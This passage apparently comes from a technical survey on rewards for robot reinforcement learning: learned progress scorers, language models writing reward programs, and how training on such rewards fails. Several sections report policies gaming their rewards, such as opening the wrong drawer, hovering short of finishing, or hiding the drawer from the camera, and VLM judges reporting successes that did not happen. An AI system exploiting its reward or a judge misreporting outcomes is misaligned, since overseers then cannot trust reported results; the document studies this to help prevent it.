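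Both training sets partly follow this principle. RoboReward allows its alternative commands to mention only visible objects. Robometer takes half of its mismatched pairs from the same dataset, and its data include scenes with easily confused objects, such as a light tray and a dark one. Yet RoboReward's errors with the bowl show that plausible alternative commands don't guarantee that a model follows the instruction. A direct test would keep the scene fixed, record each possible task in it, and score every video against every instruction.

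### Improving a policy that already works

These reward models are mostly useful for improving a robot that already succeeds sometimes. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three scorers on video from 24 sources. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one detects whether the task is complete, and one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal. Each experiment started with a policy trained by imitation.

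In simulation, the starting policy succeeded in 55.6% of trials. Further training with the progress scorer raised this to 58.9%, while Robometer raised it to 57.4% and the simulator's own reward to 60.7%. RoboReward 8B lowered it to 53.4%, and training with the sum of the three scorers' outputs gave 55.3%. The differences are small and each figure comes from a single training run, so the order could easily change if the runs were repeated.

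The results were clearer on real robots, where the progress scores helped select data for imitation. For each task, the robot made 60 attempts. Wu and colleagues copied the highest-scoring attempts several times, cut others off soon after their peak score, and discarded the worst. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting data. Each percentage comes from 60 trials.

| Task | Before | Selected by an untrained VLM | Selected by the trained scorer |
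|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The trained scorer helped on every task, while the untrained VLM made the drawer policy much worse. But the trained scorer's progress estimates were rough, with an average error of 0.30 against elapsed-time labels. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.27 if all eleven levels were equally common in that test. When Wu and colleagues compared the scores with the simulator's own signals, the scorer ordered about 80% of pairs correctly on attempts by the original policy, so the elapsed-time labels may account for part of the error.

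### Elapsed time is a poor measure of progress

Suppose a demonstrator takes 2 seconds to reach a drawer, 16 seconds to grip the handle, including several failed tries, and 2 seconds to pull the drawer open. Elapsed-time labels would count gripping the handle as 80% of the task and pulling the drawer open as 10%.

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, had a large VLM split 400,000 recordings into subtasks. If a recording lasts T seconds and has K subtasks, a subtask that takes d seconds gets the weight

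w = K × d / T, limited to between 0.75 and 1.25

Its share of the total progress is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The limits keep a slow subtask from taking over the scale:

| Subtask | Duration | Share by elapsed time | Share in ProcVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the handle | 2 s | 10% | 27% |
| Grip it | 16 s | 80% | 45% |
| Pull the drawer open | 2 s | 10% | 27% |

Within each subtask, the progress label rises with the amount of change in the picture, so it barely rises while the arm stands still. A failed grasp also changes the picture, so it raises the label too. The label can never fall, even if a demonstrator drops something and must pick it up again. Errors in the VLM's subtask boundaries also affect the labels.

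ProcVLM estimates progress by writing down the remaining steps and then giving a score. Without extra training, its scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with frame order in successful real-robot videos from RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures. Training on one successful demonstration per task raised the correlation to 0.91, while Robometer's stayed at about 0.41. Feng and colleagues also used ProcVLM to fine-tune a real robot on imperfect demonstrations of stacking bowls. After 10,000 training steps, the robot's success score, which includes partial credit, was 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary imitation.

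*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) points out that a sentence specifies the goal but not how much each step towards it is worth. When a robot closes a drawer, touching the drawer could count as 20% of the task or as 60%, and "close the drawer" fits both.

Yuheng therefore takes a few frames from one successful demonstration, each with a progress value that the user can choose. For a new camera image, it outputs a probability πᵢ for each reference frame i. With pᵢ for that frame's progress value, the estimate is

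p̂ = Σ πᵢ pᵢ

If touching the handle is worth 0.3 and a half-open drawer is worth 0.6, an image that gets a probability of 0.5 for each scores 0.45. The demonstration can come from another robot or a person's hands, but the user has to supply it, so a text description alone no longer defines the reward.

Yuheng was trained on only 16,321 recordings, including many flawed and failed attempts. AI models labelled them using a written scale for each task, and these labels can stay flat or fall during a recording. When Liu and colleagues trained the same network on elapsed time instead, its error per frame roughly doubled. Yuheng's 4B version also beat Robometer, which uses a VLM of the same size, on a benchmark of new tasks that included many failures. A dataset of a million recordings can therefore lose much of its advantage if its labels measure the wrong thing.

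### Turning a progress score into a reward

Even a perfect progress score can be a bad reward if the robot receives it at every step. Suppose the score rises from 0.1 to 1.0 over ten steps as the robot opens a drawer, and the episode then ends. Without discounting, the total reward is 5.5. A robot that stops just short of finishing and keeps the score at 0.9 for 100 steps receives 90.

Rewarding the change in the score removes this incentive. With pₜ for the score after step t, the reward is

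rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

This is Ng and colleagues' shaping rule without discounting, with the progress score as the potential, so the rewards add up to the last score minus the first. The table assumes a score of 0 before the first step, so the robot gets 0.9 in total for reaching a score of 0.9 and nothing for staying there. Liang and colleagues used another solution in their bowl experiment. They subtracted 1 from Robometer's progress score at each step until the model detected success.

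| What the robot does | Raw score | Change in score | Raw score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer in ten steps | 5.5 | 1.0 | −3.5 |
| Hovers at 0.9 for 100 steps | 90 | 0.9 | −10 |

With the penalty, the robot loses 0.1 for each step it hovers, so it does best by finishing quickly. But a false success signal also stops the penalty. Rewarding changes in the score has a similar weakness. Scoring mistakes in the middle of an episode cancel out in the total, but if the last score is 1.0 for a closed drawer, the robot keeps the full reward.

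Discounting lets the robot collect a small net reward for making progress and then undoing it. If the robot opens the drawer a little and closes it again on the next step, it gains 0.5 and then loses 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the later loss counts for slightly less, leaving a net reward of 0.005. The full shaping rule prevents this by using γpₜ − pₜ₋₁ instead.

A learned progress score is a form of reward shaping, so someone or something still has to decide how much reward partial progress earns. Popov and colleagues set those values by hand for their brick-stacking arm. In Robometer, they depend largely on how long demonstrators took over each step. In ProcVLM, they depend on how a VLM divides the task. Yuheng returns to values set by hand, but the user assigns numbers to pictures rather than writing formulas for sensor readings.

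## Language models that write the reward as code

Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to turn a task description into a reward formula, a short program that uses quantities such as the gripper's position. The language model works only before and between training runs. During a run, the simulator executes the program, so no model has to judge camera images at every step.

### A reward program for one drawer

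This invented program rewards opening a drawer by 30 centimetres. Distances are in metres. An episode ends when the drawer is open or after 200 steps.

```
def reward(gripper_pos, handle_pos, opening, last_opening):
    reach = 1 - tanh(5 * distance(gripper_pos, handle_pos))
    pull  = (opening - last_opening) / 0.30
    done  = 1 if opening >= 0.30 else 0
    return 0.02 * reach + 1 * pull + 10 * done
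```

- `reach` is 1 when the gripper is at the handle, about 0.54 at a distance of 10 centimetres and almost 0 at half a metre.
- `pull` is the fraction of the 30 centimetres that the drawer moved in this step. It adds up to 1 over a full opening and is negative when the drawer slides back.
- `done` is the sparse reward for success.

The last line multiplies each term by a weight. Suppose the weight for `reach` were 0.2 instead of 0.02. The table gives the undiscounted totals over the 180 steps left when the gripper reaches the handle.

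| What the robot does next | Weight 0.02 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls the drawer open in 30 steps | 11.6 | 17 |
| Holds the handle until time runs out | 3.6 | 36 |

With the larger weight, or any weight above about 0.07, the robot earns the most reward by never opening the drawer, as in the handle-tapping example. Rewarding only the change in `reach`, following Ng and colleagues' shaping rule, would prevent this.

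A language model that writes such a program shapes the reward in place of a person, by choosing the terms and their weights. A program can also express things that LOReL's two images couldn't. For "close the drawer slowly", it can subtract a penalty for the drawer's speed.

### Filling in a reward that people wrote

In the most cautious version, people write the reward terms and the language model fills in the details. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used rewards of the form

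R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from one target ψᵢ, such as a desired height. The function nᵢ turns this difference into a penalty that is never negative, and wᵢ is its weight. The reward reaches its maximum of 0 when the robot meets every target. For "open the drawer", the system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 fills in a template that describes the motion in words: the palm should move close to the drawer handle, and the drawer should be open.
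2. A second prompt has GPT-4 turn this description into calls to ready-made functions. One call penalises the distance between palm and handle. Another sets the drawer's target to 1, on a scale from 0 for closed to 1 for open.
3. A motion optimiser, MuJoCo MPC, uses a physics simulation to find a sequence of actions with a high reward. The robot starts to carry it out while the optimiser keeps replanning from the latest state.

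No policy needs training, so a user can watch the result and correct it within the same conversation. People still did part of the reward shaping by setting the default weights, 5 for the distance and 10 for the drawer.

Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand. The system reliably solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 called ready-made movements, such as closing the hand. When the researchers left out the written motion description for a drawer-opening task, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle. The optimiser then got no useful signal until the hand happened to move the drawer.

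A language model can also supply just the goal. *LARG2, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (Perez, Proux and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to write functions that output target positions for objects. A simulated arm had already learned to move objects to given positions, so a new instruction, such as arranging three cubes in a right-angled triangle, required no new training. Of the functions for 32 tasks, 87.5% passed an automatic check. Most of the robot's failures came from targets beyond the arm's reach. In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the task-specific part of the reward for nine tasks, while people supplied the bonus for lifting and the penalty for using many actions.

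### Text2Reward writes the whole formula

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write the entire reward. The prompt contains the instruction and a description of the environment as Python classes, which list quantities such as the gripper's position and the drawer's joint position. It can also include an expert's reward for a similar task. A Python interpreter runs the code and returns any error messages to GPT-4, which corrects the code. This reduced the share of programs with errors from about 10% to almost zero. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the reward in simulation.

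The program can use conditions, for example to reward lifting only after the robot has grasped the object. Xie and colleagues tested how much conditions matter by rewriting experts' rewards as sums without them. The rewritten rewards worked reasonably well on three simple tasks but failed on three harder ones.

One of GPT-4's published rewards for opening a cabinet drawer contains a mistake much like the wrong weight above. It adds 1 at every step in which the drawer's handle isn't moving, even if the drawer is closed. Opening the drawer by 30 centimetres would raise the reward by only 0.12 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, which the researchers used for some of their training, that gain adds up to at most 2.4. The robot would lose the bonus of 1 at every step in which the drawer moved noticeably, so opening it would increase the total reward only if the movement took about two steps.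 The benchmark's expert reward gives its bonus for a motionless drawer only once the drawer is open. GPT-4 also required an open drawer for its large bonus when the prompt included an expert's reward for another task.

After training, a person can watch a video of the robot and describe what is wrong. In a cube-stacking task, the robot placed one cube on the other but didn't let go. The first comment was that the robot should release the cube, and the second was that the reward should be denser to make success more reliable. With an expert example in the original prompt, these two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, but based them only on the videos and learning curves.

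Feedback can also supply details that an instruction left out. When told to lie down, a simulated four-legged robot lay upside down until a user specified which way its body should face.

### Eureka trains a policy on every candidate

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the person's comments with an automatic search:

1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define its variables, without the original reward. It writes 16 reward programs.
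2. Each program that runs without errors trains its own policy.
3. A separate fitness function scores the policies on the actual task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, with a record of how its fitness and each of its reward terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.
5. After five rounds, the search returns the program with the highest fitness.

The record helps because a fitness score alone doesn't show which part of the reward needs work. If one term stays flat throughout training, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

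The fitness function came with each benchmark, and for 20 of the 29 tasks it was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Eureka therefore automates reward shaping but still needs someone to supply the sparse reward. *RDA* (2026) removes this requirement by using a VLM to identify, from images of the robot's attempts, which subtasks the robot completed and what went wrong.

| System | What the language model writes | What produces the movement | What guides revisions |
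|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | Targets for ready-made terms | Motion optimiser | A user's comments |
| Text2Reward | A complete reward program | Policy trained in simulation | Error messages and a user's comments |
| Eureka | Many complete reward programs | A new policy for each program | Fitness scores and training records |

### Do these rewards beat human-written ones?

Eureka is best known for outperforming human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% figure appears to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka did better than the human reward or about as well on 24 of the 29 tasks. Text2Reward matched or beat expert rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks and clearly beat them on four.

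In both cases, the human rewards came with the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning researchers wrote them, so they are a serious standard, but nobody asked these experts to compete under the same conditions. Eureka ran its search five times per task, generating up to 400 candidate programs in total, and selected among them with the same fitness function that later served as the test. It therefore compared one existing human reward with the best of these candidates. However, both teams kept training settings that suited the human rewards, which put the generated ones at a disadvantage.

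The results are good evidence that a language model with a large simulation budget can replace much of an engineer's trial and error, but weaker evidence that it writes a better reward on its first attempt. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example in which Eureka wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. All eight passed the code check, but the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. The study compared six such methods with equal training budgets and found that later rounds mostly adjust weights. Only four of the 30 design choices it tested clearly helped.

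A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In the same study, nine policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote controllers that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The human-written rewards in these benchmarks are imperfect, so a higher score can come from exploiting their flaws more effectively.

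### A real hand that rotates objects by touch

*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Eureka for a real four-fingered hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. The hand must rotate an object without letting it touch the palm, whether the palm faces up or down. The simulation has more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's original examples.

Eureka's original prompt did not produce a working reward for this task with any of the five language models tested. Field and colleagues made two changes. They listed every variable with its name and type, and they let the language model scale the bonus for success and the penalty for failure. Eureka had added a fixed bonus to the reward the model wrote, so the bonus could be far too small or too large compared with the other terms. With GPT-4o, either change alone left the solve rate at 0%, but both together raised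 it to 84%. The other four models reached 10% to 31%.

In simulation, policies trained on the best generated rewards averaged 5.1 to 5.3 rotations per episode, compared with 4.7 for a carefully tuned human reward. But they lost control of the object sooner, so their episodes lasted 22 to 24 seconds, compared with 27. On the real hand, the policy trained on a generated reward was faster and more stable than the human-designed baseline.

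The search would have been impossible on the real hand. For each language model and prompt, the researchers tried 100 reward programs, running each for 150 million simulation steps. At the hand's 20 steps per second, one run would take about 87 days. The best program then needed another 8 billion steps of training.

*Eureka*'s approach makes sense when there is enough computing power for this much simulation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a less demanding alternative in which a model revises the robot's control code after each trial, without reinforcement learning. This method adapts faster but does less well on tasks that benefit from a lot of practice.

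### What the code needs to measure

The drawer program needs a value for `opening`. A simulator provides the exact value, but a real robot may have only a camera image. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider reward code most practical in simulation or in settings with extra sensors.

One solution is to estimate the missing variables. For a real arm, Yu and colleagues fitted a box around each object using an object detector and a depth measurement, and located the table with a printed marker. Xie and colleagues estimated the positions of cubes with an image segmentation model and a depth camera. Both teams showed real robots handling simple objects, but errors in the estimated positions carry over into any calculation that uses them.

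Text2Touch doesn't need these variables on the real robot. A teacher policy first learns in simulation, with access to the object's exact position and speed. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from joint and touch readings alone. The real hand runs only the student, so it doesn't have to compute the reward, but it also can't use that reward to keep learning outside the simulator.

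Moving the code to another simulator causes a different problem, because simulators name and measure things differently. In Text2Reward, the cabinet drawer has a joint position and a target position. In Language to Rewards, the drawer's opening is a fraction between 0 and 1. Meta-World, another benchmark in the Text2Reward experiments, gives the positions of the handled object and the goal, so a program would have to calculate the drawer's opening from them.

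A wrong name usually stops the program with an error, but a wrong unit can be worse because it may go unnoticed. If `opening` were a fraction instead of a length in metres, the program above would run normally and give the full reward for a drawer only 30% open.

The reward terms for the drawer could apply to any robot once the names and units match. The `reach` term also needs a definition of the gripper's position, which is less obvious for a hand with five fingers. Yu and colleagues had to write a separate motion template for each type of robot. A robot that takes different commands must still learn its own movements.

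Newer methods still depend on named variables. The prompt in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) lists the positions of the gripper, object and goal, and includes a threshold for success.

### Reading the code and writing it again

Defenders of reward code can reply that a mismatch between environments is easier to fix in a program than in a neural network. An engineer can read the program, change a unit and test it on a few known situations, or have the language model write a new version for each environment. Eureka used the same general prompt for ten robots. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), a Eureka-style baseline built on GPT-6 Astra creates the simulated task and its evaluator before writing the rewards.

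Generated programs can also be easier to read than those written by people. The best generated reward in the Text2Touch simulations had 24 lines and used 7 variables, while the human-written reward had 111 lines and used 66. Perez and colleagues had the language model write tests for its own reward functions, for example to check that the reward was positive or negative when it should be.

This reply is convincing for errors a careful reader can spot, such as wrong names, wrong units, or the bonus for a motionless drawer, but less so for weights. In the drawer program, both 0.02 and 0.2 look reasonable, and the difference becomes clear only after someone adds up the rewards over a whole episode or trains a policy, much as with the four reward values in Booth and colleagues' study.

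Writing new code takes little effort, but changing the reward usually means training the policy again. New code also can't supply a measurement that the simulator or robot doesn't provide. If neither measures how hard the gripper presses on the handle, the program can't penalise pressing too hard, however the instruction is worded.

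## What goes wrong when a robot is trained on a text reward

An engineer can read a reward program and find the line that rewards a closed drawer, but a learned judge has no such line, so its mistakes are often found only after a robot has trained on them. Human judges have the same problem. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot that learned to grasp from people who watched it on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. Because they had only one camera view, the robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

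Developers usually test a judge on existing recordings, but training produces new behaviour. It also makes the robot repeat whatever earns a reward more often, including behaviour that the judge rewards by mistake.

### Most rewards can go to failures

Suppose again that 2% of a robot's early attempts to open the left drawer succeed, but that the judge is much better than the best model in FailBench, passing 90% of successes and only 5% of failures.

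| | Attempts | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 | 18 |
| Failures | 980 | 49 |
| All | 1,000 | 67 |

The judge rewards 6.7% of the attempts, but only about 27% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. On a set of recordings where half the attempts succeed, 95% of the same judge's rewards would be correct.

Training then makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, whether or not it opens the drawer. Suppose every rewarded kind of attempt becomes 20 times as common relative to the unrewarded kinds.

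| Kind of attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success, rewarded | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Success, missed | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Failure, rewarded | 4.9% | 43.1% |
| Failure, not rewarded | 93.1% | 41.0% |

During training, the robot's success rate rises from 2% to 16%, but the share of failures that the judge passes also rises, from 5% to 51%. The judge itself hasn't changed. The robot now produces fewer failures that the judge would catch and more that it wrongly passes.

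In this example, 73% of rewards are mistaken before and after. The share rises if fooling the judge is easier than doing the task. Suppose the robot can open the drawer in three out of ten tries but can hide it behind the gripper in nine out of ten. If the judge counts a hidden drawer as open, hiding it earns about three times as much reward. With enough training, the robot would hide the drawer every time, and every reward would be mistaken.

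### Missed successes mostly cost time

If a robot succeeded in 20 of 1,000 attempts, a judge that missed half of the successes but never rewarded a failure would give 10 rewards. All 10 would be correct, so the robot would learn the right behaviour, but more slowly.

Missed successes are also fewer than wrongly rewarded failures at the same error rate. In the drawer example, rewarding 5% of failures adds 49 wrong rewards, while missing 5% of successes withholds one correct reward. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested both kinds of error by changing correct rewards at random. Performance dropped sharply as more failures earned rewards, but withholding rewards did much less harm.

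Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found the same difference in games and simulated navigation. An undeserved reward makes the agent look closer to the goal than it is, because it still has to go back and carry out the instruction. Agents rewarded for image-text similarity often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. The similarity scores stayed high even when the researchers reversed a recording or put "do not" in front of the instruction.

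Missed successes can do more harm when they follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained language models with a checker that rejected every answer written in English. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, so the error only delayed its training. But if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, a model can't learn that subject from it. Similarly, a robot might learn to move an arm that blocks the judge's view of the open drawer, but it can't learn the task if the camera never shows the drawer.

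### A nut that never reached the peg

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a VLM's rewards to train a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, the VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, received the video so far and was supposed to output 1 only if the task was complete, and 0 otherwise. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The VLM often gave a reward as soon as the arm had picked up the nut.

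On clips from three demonstrations, the reward model marked the task as complete in 5.3% of those where the nut wasn't yet on the peg, but in only 0.6% of those where it was. Despite the low false-positive rate, stopping early was therefore a better way to earn rewards than finishing.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and uses a few demonstrations to rewrite its instruction before the robot starts training:

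1. A program cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive steps. Labels show whether the task is complete at the end of each clip.
2. A second VLM receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration and some clips that the judge got wrong. It writes a new instruction.
3. The judge scores all the clips with the new instruction, and the program keeps the instruction if the results improve.
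4. After 100 rounds, the search ends. The program runs ten such searches and keeps the best instruction.

The score in step 3 is

score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips recognised

Recognising finished clips has so little weight that rejecting one more percentage point of unfinished clips adds as much to the score as recognising every finished one. An instruction that makes the VLM always answer 0, even for finished clips, therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. A search can get stuck on such an instruction, so the method runs several searches.

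| Task | Finished clips recognised, before → after | Unfinished clips passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Pick up a can and place it | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

The new instruction for the first task describes the nut as a grey circular object and requires it to sit fully on the peg, with no visible gap, in the final frame. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions had higher success rates on all four tasks in one simulated benchmark, by up to 40%. With a rewritten instruction, a real arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-defined check of the gripper's position. After around 100 episodes, it succeeded about 20% more often than with the original instruction.

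The zeros in the last column come from the same clips that the search used to choose the instructions. These clips show unfinished parts of good attempts, so they contain no dropped nuts or wrong objects. Some of the new instructions also include conditions barely related to the task. One for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot to be visible, and one for closing a box requires the box to be off the table. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions could fit the demonstrations too closely and stop working when visual conditions change. They suggest using demonstrations from several camera angles.

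Demonstrations can also provide a standard for each movement. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a model on successful recordings alone to predict how the scene should change next. The reward depends on how closely the actual change matches the prediction in direction and size. A change in the right direction but half the predicted size earns 0.35 out of 1, and hovering near the goal without moving earns about −0.3. They report less reward hacking than with progress scores.

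### CriticHack: learning to open the wrong drawer

The nut example is easy to detect because the robot never succeeds. In CriticHack, Luo and colleagues studied a less obvious problem, in which robots get better at the task and at a particular kind of failure at the same time.

In the drawer task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. A trial counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm doesn't do this and instead opens the upper drawer, which starts partly open, by more than 20 millimetres further. In the second task, the arm must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a similar red cube or a blue one nearby as a decoy. The simulator's exact object positions, which the reward models don't receive, determine the true outcome.

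The main experiments started with a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random commands. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusted all 252 million of its parameters. Each run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts. For comparison, other runs used the true reward, which is the simulator's own measure of task completion. The measure of hacking is how many more wrong-object failures occur with a learned reward than with the true reward.

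The table gives percentages of attempts. The simulated drawer results use 512 starting situations for each policy. The real-robot results come from 120 attempts per row by a Franka arm, which ran the simulation-trained policies without further training.

| Reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
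| Robometer's success probability | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Robometer's progress score with a step penalty | 22.9 | 25.2 | – | – |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Simulator's task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Every reward raised the success rate, but the three ordinary learned rewards also raised wrong-drawer failures by about 11 percentage points. The simulator's reward barely changed those failures. Someone tracking only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer was working well.

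Robometer had also passed an accuracy test. On the initial policy's attempts, it scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. That figure fell to 54% when the only failures included were attempts that opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because about five in six failures achieved little and received low scores. When the instruction named the upper drawer instead, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one.

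### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo and colleagues explain these results with a formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Here r is the attempt's reward, and a smaller β lets the policy change more. After a little training, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for the attempts it competes with. On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes became more common and attempts that did nothing became less common.

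In the stacking task, the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted the result for three arrangements of the cubes. In the arrangement they expected to fail, the policy went from stacking the wrong cube in 20% of attempts to doing so in 69%. In the other two, it stopped stacking the wrong cube, and its success rate reached 88% and 84%.

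This suggests a check that takes little human labour. Before training, someone watches 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy (labelling a whole training run would mean watching 5,040) and marks the wrong-object failures. If their average reward is higher than that of the attempts they compete with, the reward needs fixing. The check was right in all nine main studies, and in seven of them the prediction was made before training. However, it covers only the types of failure someone thinks to mark, and a single camera view can mislead human checkers too, as it did those who watched the claw.

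The fix in the last row of the table needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its original position, re-renders the images and gives them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then gets no reward. Withholding the reward whenever another object had moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The fix requires a simulator during training, but the policies it produced also worked on the real arm.

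### Does accuracy on recordings predict training results?

Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of different accuracy, mostly versions of one model saved at different stages of its training. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy on separate recordings and the policies' eventual performance.

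In one set of drawer experiments, CriticHack compared two measures of the reward with the later change in wrong-drawer failures. The first, how well the reward separated successes from these failures at the start, had a correlation of only 0.10 with that change. The second, the gap between the average reward for these failures and the average for all attempts, had a correlation of 0.80.

The two findings are compatible. A much more accurate reward model usually trains a better policy, so testing reward models on recordings helps to reject bad ones. But a single accuracy figure doesn't predict which failures a policy will learn.

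*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, is a theoretical study of regret, or how far a policy falls short of the best possible one on the true reward. A low enough error in the reward model guarantees low regret if the test data include every situation with at least some probability. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward model can meet that error and still lead to a very bad policy.

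For example, suppose the gripper hides the drawer in one out of 1,000 recorded images, and the reward model wrongly gives those images full marks but scores all the others correctly. Its error rate is 0.1%, but the policy with the highest reward always hides the drawer. The theorem is about the worst case, so it shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is likely. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some reward hacking is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large.

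### Judges that are easy to fool and judges that say too little

Training can fail because of reward hacking, but also because the reward signal is too weak to learn from. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, distinguish the two by comparing the progress a model predicts with the robot's real progress. High predicted progress with little real progress means reward hacking. If both are low, the model has correctly scored the attempt as a failure, but its reward gives the robot too little guidance to improve.

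Researchers tested several models as the only reward for robots on 40 tasks, in four simulation environments and on a real robot. Each robot started with random movements and had no demonstrations, true rewards or success labels. The researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, is an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model trained to describe what has changed since the last step and then estimate progress. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Robots trained with Robometer or RoboReward almost never succeeded outside one of the simulation environments.

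GPT-5 and Gemini failed mostly through reward hacking, while SOLE-R1's failures came more often from weak signals. The researchers also watched 100 attempts in total and recorded the main error in each failure, so these percentages are rough:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
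| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't determine an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on signs such as a gripper near a handle | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

SOLE-R1 tends to give a low score when it is unclear whether the robot is holding an object. This makes it less likely to reward a failed grasp as a success, but a robot that has almost managed a grasp may get no reward for its progress.

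Its training data seem to explain much of its resistance to hacking. In simulation, the researchers inserted random movements into good demonstrations to create real mistakes and recoveries. When they trained a version without these, reward hacking increased substantially, even though the data still included reversed videos. Reversing a successful video shows progress being lost, but it can't show most of the ways an untrained robot fails. Removing the written reasoning mainly made the reward weaker and noisier.

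More cameras could help with the errors in the third row, which were most common when only one view clearly showed the object. They wouldn't have prevented the wrong-drawer failures, because both drawers were in plain view.

Results for SOLE-R1 give another reason not to judge reward models on recordings alone. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared reward models on three sets of recordings. Their method beat SOLE-R1 but only matched Robometer and RoboReward. This suggests that SOLE-R1 ranks below those two models on recordings, although it had clearly beaten both when used as a reward for training.

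### Stricter thresholds and retraining the judge

A stricter threshold reduces mistaken rewards but misses more successes. In the earlier drawer example, suppose a stricter judge rewards 60% of successes and 0.5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, it gives 12 correct rewards and about 5 wrong ones, so 71% of its rewards are correct instead of 27%. But the robot now gets about 17 rewards instead of 67. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between keeping false positives low and detecting enough successes for the robot to learn.

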